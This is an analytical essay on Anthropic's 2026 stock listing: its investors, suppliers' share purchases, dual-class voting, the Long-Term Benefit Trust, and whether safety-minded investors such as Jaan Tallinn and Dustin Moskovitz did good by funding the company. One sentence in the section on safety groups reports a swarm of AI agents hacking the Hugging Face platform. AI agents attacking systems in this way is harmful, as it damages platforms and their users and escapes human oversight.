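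Bessemer Venture Partners warned in an internal memo in April 2024 that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Bessemer's stake was worth about $10 billion when Anthropic listed.

A few small investors did have a social purpose. Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation took a tiny stake to show what investing in "good AI" might look like, according to ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha*. Omidyar Network belongs to Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Sam Altman had proposed Pierre as one of OpenAI's governors in 2015. Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network said it had held productive talks with Anthropic and praised the company's openness about its model and its expected economic effects. These investors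 come closest to Jaan Tallinn's position in 2021, though they seem to worry more about AI's general effects on society than about extinction.

Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund that joined the Series H, is harder to classify. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked on safety at OpenAI and before that at Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. He takes the dangers of AI seriously, but his fund exists to profit from his unconventional forecast that very powerful systems will arrive soon, so in practice it is a conventional investor.

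### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic refused on principle to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 this refusal could have cost its shareholders money. Amodei said that in a narrow set of cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Talks with the Defense Department failed on February 27.

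Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that the dispute endangered more than $60 billion from over 200 venture investors, half of it invested only a month earlier. Fortune (2026) interviewed several investors and found them divided. Some had bought shares directly and others through special purpose vehicles, and one had recently sold. The magazine noted that the largest investors, such as Amazon, would have more say than the roughly 270 others.

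Anthropic still raised money despite the division. Three months later it completed its Series H at two and a half times the February valuation, and several Series G investors took part again. Investors may have approved of Anthropic's position or merely decided that its revenue mattered more than one government customer.

There is no sign in Anthropic's valuations that investors penalized it for defying the Pentagon. They valued the company at about 27 times its annualized revenue at the Series G and about 21 times at the Series H. But the multiple had already fallen from about 37 at the Series F, well before the dispute, as usually happens when a company grows.

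### The listing and the suppliers' $26 billion

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company and its underwriters eventually sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that. Each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of shares, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together that is nearly $2 billion, so the founders seem to have been nearly the only sellers apart from the company.

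Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. In total, the listing brought in $119.5 billion, more than the four previous rounds together.

Part of the private sale replaced money that Anthropic was already expecting. Google had conditionally agreed to provide another $20 billion, and the $10 billion it paid at the listing came out of that sum. AMD's $2.5 billion counted against a promise of up to $5 billion, which depended on deliveries of its chips. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, calculates that this turned $12.5 billion of earlier financing into cash, nearly half of the $26 billion. Anthropic no longer had to meet conditions to receive that money, so Google and AMD gave up some of the leverage they had from being able to withhold it.

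Five of the seven buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing, directly or through partners. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, supplied equipment and had offered to lend Anthropic money to pay for it. Much of the cash will go back to companies like these. Anthropic kept about $117 billion after fees, and $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, was due within 12 months of the end of September.

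Issuing about 1.4 billion new shares diluted everyone else again. The long-standing holder who had kept 75% of their original percentage stake through the Series H would have kept 67% to 69% of it after the listing, depending on how one counts the total shares.

### Who owned Anthropic

The table lists the largest known holdings, valued at the offer price. Lichtenberg's figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes come from the final prospectus. The figures for the two venture firms are estimates based on the $25 billion that Dina reports for each.

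| Holder | Shares | Percentage of shares in issue | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion |
| The seven founders together | about 1.67 billion | about 12.6% | about $139 billion |
| Lightspeed | about 0.3 billion | about 2.3% | about $25 billion |
| Menlo Ventures | about 0.3 billion | about 2.3% | about $25 billion |

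No venture firm held more than 5% of Anthropic. Lightspeed had led one round and co-led another, and Menlo had first invested in 2023, but each owned less than a fifth as much as Google. Amazon and Google together had paid about $51 billion for shares worth $308 billion.

Amazon's position is larger than the table shows. It still held convertible notes that it could not fully convert because of the 12% limit it had chosen not to waive. If all the notes were converted, Amazon would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company.

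Some reports give slightly different percentages for Amazon and Google. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) used a preliminary version of the filing, and both numbers are lower in the final version.

### Why the valuations differ

Reports that week valued Anthropic at between $1.1 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The figures differed because the share price changed and because the reports counted different numbers of shares.

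If Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of the company, about 13.3 billion shares existed. A listed company's market value is usually this number multiplied by the share price. A "fully diluted" valuation also includes shares the company would have to issue later, for example to employees with stock awards and to holders of convertible notes. Dina's figure of $1.6 trillion at $88.91 a share implies about 18 billion fully diluted shares. Amazon's remaining notes account for about 1.5 billion of the difference.

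| Share price | Shares in issue (13.3 billion) | Fully diluted (18 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $83, the offer price | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $88.91, the close on the second day | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| About $97, the close on the first day | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate of $1.1 trillion, made at a price of about $85, belongs in the first column of values, and Lichtenberg's $1.5 trillion belongs in the second. Investors in private rounds usually count fully diluted shares, so the Series H valuation of $965 billion should be compared with the $1.5 trillion. By that measure, Anthropic's value rose about 55% in six months.

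The same difference affects ownership percentages. Bloomberg reported that Lightspeed and Menlo each owned less than 2%, which fits their holdings only if the percentage is calculated from the fully diluted share count. Comparing that figure with Amazon's 14.6% makes the venture firms' stakes look smaller than they were.

### Who could vote

The shares that suppliers bought in the private sale, like those Amazon and Google already held, carried no general votes. The public's Class A votes can never add up to a majority, because the founders' single Class F share always has 50.1% of the total. That share gains votes automatically whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock.

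Dual-class structures like this have become common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Founders in most such companies hold shares with extra votes and lose power as they sell them. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would normally make them lose control. Because the Class F share has no economic value and is separate from their other holdings, they can give away almost everything else and keep their majority.

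The share belongs to a company owned by the seven founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Any four of them can decide how it votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. If the seven cannot produce a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain members for 90 days.

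The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Even if every share that Amazon and Google did not own were Class A, these would add almost nine percentage points to the founders' share of the vote, bringing it to about 59%. At the listing, the founders held a comfortable majority of the votes and about an eighth of the economic value.

However, they can't choose the whole board. The general vote elects three of the seven directors. Since February 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the right to elect the other four through its Class T share, which doesn't expire. A majority of the board can replace the chief executive, so the trust could in principle elect directors who would remove Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, that power would be limited when the staff backed the founders. Staff support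 helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive after its board fired him in 2023.

The trust had also changed since 2023, when its members included Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher. At the time of the listing, one of its five seats was empty. The four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who still chaired it; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research centre; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Experienced outsiders may resist a determined chief executive better than specialists would, but they will depend more on the company to tell them which risks are serious.

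### Influence without votes

The cloud companies have no votes at Anthropic, but they supply its computing and help sell Claude. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing, in addition to its $121.3 billion commitment to Google. Between January and September 2026, customers who bought Claude through the cloud companies' marketplaces supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue, four times their share in 2023. The cloud companies take a fee on those sales and can see some of Anthropic's prices.

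Amazon and Google also sell competing models. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its cloud partners may put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and may learn things that help them compete. It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships as its chair, told Axios that the investments created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

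As Zinner points out, suppliers have contractual rights over payments, deliveries and unpaid rent that their shares do not give them, but the existence of those rights is not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. A company also has a legal incentive to mention every conflict it can think of when warning buyers of its stock. Still, a cloud company that supplied Anthropic's computers and handled a large part of its sales would hardly need a vote to influence it.

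### Safety and the share price

Anthropic reminds buyers on the first page of its filing that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally choose safety over profit. This warns investors that a decision made for safety, such as holding back a profitable model, could lower the share price. Stockholders who disliked the decision could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders.

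No shareholder could reverse an unpopular decision by Anthropic, but a resulting fall in the share price would still put pressure on the company. Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock and may want to sell more shares to finance its computing commitments.

Mowshowitz argues that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce them, because it wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. He also notes that Anthropic describes using AI to speed up its own AI research as central to its business, and that the company says it will lose to competitors if it fails at this. Many safety researchers consider this kind of self-improvement one of the most dangerous things a lab could attempt.

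Axios had suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's public benefit status. A rough comparison with OpenAI shows at most a small discount. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion, so the offer price valued the company at around 22 times revenue. OpenAI's autumn valuation was about 25 times its revenue. But OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with a nonprofit that appoints its directors, and it had trouble finding enough buyers at its price. The gap could just as easily exist because investors expected different growth, or because anyone could buy Anthropic's shares but only selected investors could buy OpenAI's.

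## The safety-motivated investors reassess, 2023 to 2026

Two of Anthropic's first investors responded to its listing by asking AI companies to slow down. On November 19, 2026, the day trading began, The New York Times published a statement from Dustin Moskovitz saying that AI was moving too fast. Less than three weeks later, Jaan Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if AI escaped human control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). By then Tallinn's shares were probably worth billions of dollars, and Moskovitz had given away a stake that would also have been worth billions.

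Tallinn has explained in the most detail why someone who fears AI would invest in it. He wanted to take the place of investors who did not care about risk, which is known as the displacement argument. He also hoped to have a voice inside the labs and planned to spend his gains on AI safety. One of these reasons can fail while the others hold. For example, an investor with no influence over a lab can still give away the profits.

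### How Tallinn's view changed

Tallinn was the first of these investors to lose confidence in his influence. In spring 2023 none of the leading labs he had funded signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor that April, complaining that people at the labs worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would help. Jack Clark replied that Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than the other labs he had seen, and believed it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he was not sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

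By 2025 he was defending the investment again, with qualifications. He wrote that a world in which he had refused to invest in Anthropic did not seem obviously better to him, though the difference might still become clear. He also said he was open to changing his policy, which he summarised as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

In late April 2026 the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu asked Tallinn in an interview whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model. Tallinn said he had played no direct part. He said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company and its board grew, and that events now moved too fast for someone who did not live nearby to follow. He did not think he could make a lab do something it did not want to do.

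Tallinn had also limited his own influence from the start. He told Hsu that he had deliberately not taken a board seat in 2021 because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. His account makes it less likely that Anthropic's founders kept him off the board to limit investors' power. But Luke Muehlhauser, the director he had argued for, had left the board by May 2024. Hsu thought Tallinn had a permanent right to observe board meetings, which Tallinn neither confirmed nor denied.

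Tallinn called the Mythos delay the first serious exception to his belief that AI companies will not restrain themselves, and hoped it would reduce the pressure on other labs. Founders he had backed did what he wanted, but he also believes they would have found the money without him. If he is right, that limits his credit for Anthropic's caution as much as his blame for its part in the race.

He was much less hopeful in a BBC interview that December. AI was helping to build better AI, he said, and "that process needs to stop", although people could keep using existing models during a moratorium. Although he was an Anthropic shareholder, he welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of the company's most advanced models.

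### A test of the displacement argument

Tallinn thinks AI would have advanced nearly as fast without his money, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. His critics often assume it would have advanced much more slowly.

Suppose a safety-motivated investor puts $50 million into a lab, and there is a 90% chance that someone else would have provided the same amount on the same terms. The investment has only a 10% chance of leaving the lab $50 million better off, so it adds $5 million to the lab's expected capital. In general, an investment of *I* adds *I*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that someone else would have provided the money.

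Suppose the investor also gives half of any profit to safety work. If a $50 million investment triples in value, the profit is $100 million and the gift is $50 million, ten times what the investment was expected to add to the lab. Anthropic's shares rose far more. On Forge's figures, the Series A price was $2.57 a share, and FTX's estate sold its shares for $30 each in March 2024. At that price, the same investment would have made a profit of about $534 million, and the gift would have been about $267 million.

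The table shows how many dollars would go to safety for each extra dollar the lab could expect.

| Probability that other money would have come | Expected extra capital for the lab | Safety dollars per extra lab dollar, if the shares triple | The same, at the March 2024 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $5 million | 10 | 53 |
| 0.5 | $25 million | 2 | 11 |
| 0 | $50 million | 1 | 5 |

If the shares triple and *p* is 0.9, the investment does more good than harm unless a dollar spent by the lab does over ten times as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good. If nobody else would have invested, the investment does net harm if a dollar spent by the lab does more harm than a dollar of safety work does good. Displacement therefore matters a great deal to an investor who expects an ordinary return. At the 2024 price, the gift would be five times the investment even if the investment had displaced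 no other investors.

That last result relies on hindsight, because in 2021 Tallinn could not have counted on a twelvefold gain. Most startups fail, and if a lab fails, it has still spent the investor's money on AI research, and the investor has no profit to give away.

The comparison also depends on how scarce safety money is. Tallinn told Hsu that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on building AI infrastructure and training models, and less than $1 billion on safety. On those figures, an extra $5 million for a lab is 0.0005% of annual AI spending, while a $50 million gift is at least 5% of annual safety spending. This is a good reason to think the average safety dollar makes more difference than the average AI dollar. But the same was probably true of $5 million for a new lab run by the people who built GPT-3.

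A full comparison would weigh the lab shares against other uses of the $50 million, not just against doing nothing. The investor could have given the money to safety groups in 2021, when the field was smaller and needed money sooner. Or they could have bought shares in an established chip company from existing shareholders, which would have given no new money to any lab and still produced a profit if AI did well.

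The calculation's weakest assumption is that the lab would only be $50 million poorer if nobody else invested, when it might not start at all. Anthropic has since raised more than $230 billion, including the money from its listing. If a joint refusal by worried investors in 2021 had had even a 1% chance of preventing that, it would have reduced Anthropic's expected capital by $2.3 billion, over eight times the $267 million gift. The effect on AI as a whole would have been smaller, because other labs would have received some of that money and hired many of the same researchers. The answer still depends mostly on how likely Anthropic was to start without these investors, which nobody can estimate well.

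There is little evidence about how much Anthropic needed Tallinn. Semafor reported that he contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article about how Anthropic made Tallinn a billionaire, says Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both men may have been keen to talk. Neither account establishes how easily Amodei could have raised the money elsewhere, because founders ask around whether or not they already have offers.

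### Approval and competition

Anthropic could have replaced Tallinn's money with venture capital more easily than his approval. Researchers worried about AI would have learned little about the company's intentions from an ordinary fund's investment, but Tallinn and Moskovitz had both funded safety work for years. Tallinn told Hsu that lab leaders who admit the risk of extinction seem more legitimate to their staff. He saw the billions Mark Zuckerberg spent on hiring as at least some evidence that dismissing the risk is expensive. If he is right, a respected safety funder's support could have helped Anthropic more than the money did.

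Wei Dai explained in a 2025 LessWrong discussion that he refused to invest in Anthropic largely because he did not want to signal approval. He was also concerned about adding to the danger and becoming biased. All three concerns applied even if someone else would have bought the shares. For example, owning them would still have given Dai a financial reason to think well of Anthropic.

Tallinn admitted that the worry about approval had also made him hesitate. He accepted another criticism based on functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. If ten worried investors each buy shares because they expect the other nine to fund the lab anyway, each may be right about the others, but together they fund a lab that would not have existed if all ten had refused.

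This criticism applies only if the replacement money would have come from people who think like Tallinn. He expected venture capitalists to provide it whether or not he invested. Dai did not rely on the theory either, and said he was very confused about how to apply it in practice. He guessed that different people's decisions are hardly linked in the way it requires, and based his refusal on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Tallinn replied that he had used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts.

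Another participant argued that the money had helped start one more company in the race to build AGI. He said Anthropic would have been harder to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and might have lost much of its support if people concerned about AI safety had openly opposed it. He thought they should have coordinated to prevent another such company from starting. He accepted that this would have alienated the founders, and that the safety movement would have lost its influence at Anthropic and any profits.

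Tallinn answered that the founders would have raised as much money anyway, and the critic conceded that venture investors were probably interested enough by then. That weakens the critic's argument about money but not his argument about support, because public opposition from the whole safety movement might have discouraged early employees even if the founders had plenty of money.

Some of what Tallinn told Hsu a year later supports the critic. Tallinn said Demis Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use the time to make it safer. He said the plan stopped working once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, were founded, because ideas and staff moved between the labs and kept their progress close. Tallinn had led the first investment in Anthropic, but OpenAI was founded more than five years before Anthropic, so the plan was in trouble well before he invested.

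The critic also suggested that Tallinn publish his doubts about a startup before investing, so that engineers could consider them when deciding where to work. Tallinn replied that he could not remember having such doubts about any company outside AI. He thought venture capitalists dismiss the dangers of AI mainly because they are used to assuming that startups do good. This didn't answer the suggestion in Anthropic's case, because he had discussed his doubts about the company privately in 2021, when publishing them would have been most useful to the people it was trying to hire.

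Tallinn has spoken out about AI in general while owning Anthropic shares. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter in 2023, when he already owned the shares, and in 2025 it launched a statement against rushing to build superintelligence without wide support from scientists and the public. Dai's worry about bias is harder to test. Tallinn has usually spoken more warmly of Anthropic than of its competitors, which could reflect accurate judgement, a shareholder's bias or both.

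### Gains that Tallinn could not spend

The calculation above leaves out an advantage of Tallinn's plan to give away his gains. He argues that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly. Shares in a leading lab are also likely to rise most in that case, so holding them is a little like insuring against the dangers of rapid progress.

However, he could not easily sell his shares. Anthropic began spending his money in 2021, but its shares were not publicly traded until five and a half years later. In 2025 he called this a big constraint on his giving, and admitted that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. By April 2026 he thought such AI was probably years rather than decades away.

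Tallinn's giving did increase in the meantime. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, according to figures his critic quoted. Tallinn said those figures left out about half his donations, which would put his 2024 total at around $80 million. He also said that cryptocurrency prices affected how much he could give, so Anthropic shares were not his only source of funds.

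Published figures for Tallinn's wealth are estimates. The figure of about $10 billion for his Anthropic stake in April 2026 was a guess from an AI model that Hsu had asked, and Tallinn did not confirm it. In September the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev put his total assets at €10.3 billion, counting the Anthropic stake for the first time, according to *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026) in its Russian-language sister publication, Деловые ведомости. The estimate rose to €15.5 billion with Anthropic's listing, before trading began, according to the same publication's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026).

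That is about $18 billion. Even if all of it were Anthropic stock, Tallinn would own only about 1.2% of the company's fully diluted shares, close to the percentage he once held in DeepMind. Äripäev estimates that his wealth could reach €25 billion to €30 billion in 2027, but stresses that this depends on Anthropic's share price (*Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*).

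If the estimates are roughly right, giving away a tenth of his wealth would provide about $1.8 billion, more than 20 times what he appears to have donated in 2024. He is not known to have sold any Anthropic shares since the listing, and nearly all the existing shares sold in the offering seem to have come from the founders.

### Moskovitz gives up his shares

Moskovitz said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and the other leading labs should slow down. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the opening of the New York Times article that carried this statement. The newspaper also reported that Moskovitz had been a board observer at Anthropic.

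He had also given money to OpenAI, and fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial. Anthropic was the second lab he had supported for its concern about safety and later criticised. In his statement, he did not say that he regretted investing or that other investors would have taken his place. If he invested to promote safety rather than racing, his demand that Anthropic stop racing suggests he thinks the investment at least partly failed.

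In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it on the stock market. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. A figure of about $500 million has circulated for the stake's value at the time, which would have been about 0.8% of Anthropic at the Series E valuation of $61.5 billion. After dilution in the next three rounds, the stake would have been worth around $6 billion by May 2026, which fits the newspaper's description of it as worth billions.

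The transfer makes Moskovitz's call for a slowdown more credible, since he no longer gains or loses personally when the share price moves. Tallinn still seems to own his shares, so he risks a large part of his fortune when he asks for a halt to training. Both men are arguing against what a shareholder would normally want, though Moskovitz made the transfer before most of the increase in value.

Giving the shares away does not remove every conflict of interest. The nonprofit and the groups it funds now have more to spend if Anthropic's share price rises. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell which groups it funds.

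### Safety groups and Anthropic's money

Moskovitz and Tuna's other donations suggest what the gains could pay for. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has given away so far. The organization expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, much of it for causes such as global health and animal welfare, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

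Its grants that November included $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group it had helped to start. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the attack. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that safety organisations like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. But the couple's fortune came originally from Facebook, so while Redwood is an example of what profits from Anthropic could support, it doesn't show that they have already supported such work.

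The objection to this kind of funding is that safety groups are supposed to judge the labs, and a group that called for a halt to training would be calling for something that could make its own funder much poorer. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discussed this concern, mainly in relation to Anthropic's staff. (The article disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) It quoted a commenter who feared that donors from the industry would avoid groups that threatened the industry, and that the public could come to see the groups they did fund as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders.

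Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there and led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

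Safety groups have handled this in different ways. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. Several others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

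Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A refusal to fund one group is weak evidence for Elmore's charge, because funders turn down applicants for many reasons. The Future of Life Institute's campaigns are some evidence against the broader worry, since Tallinn helped to found and lead the institute, and its demands could have cost him billions.

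In 2025, Tallinn's critic also thought that Tallinn's published grant priorities, such as certifying data centres and building a global off switch, put too little pressure on the companies. He suggested paying for local campaigns against new data centres instead. Tallinn agreed that the list was out of date and passed the criticism on to the people revising it. If the critic was right about the priorities, the calculation above overstates the benefit of investing, because it treats every dollar given to safety as useful.

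Anthropic's founders may soon be able to give far more than either early investor. They have promised to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but 1% of the founders' pledge would exceed Tallinn's estimate of annual global spending on AI safety.

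In October 2025 Coefficient admitted that it provided a large share of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and asked for other donors who could correct its blind spots. Anthropic's founders and staff could end Coefficient's dominance by donating, but they share many of its views, and one of them, Karnofsky, helped to found it.
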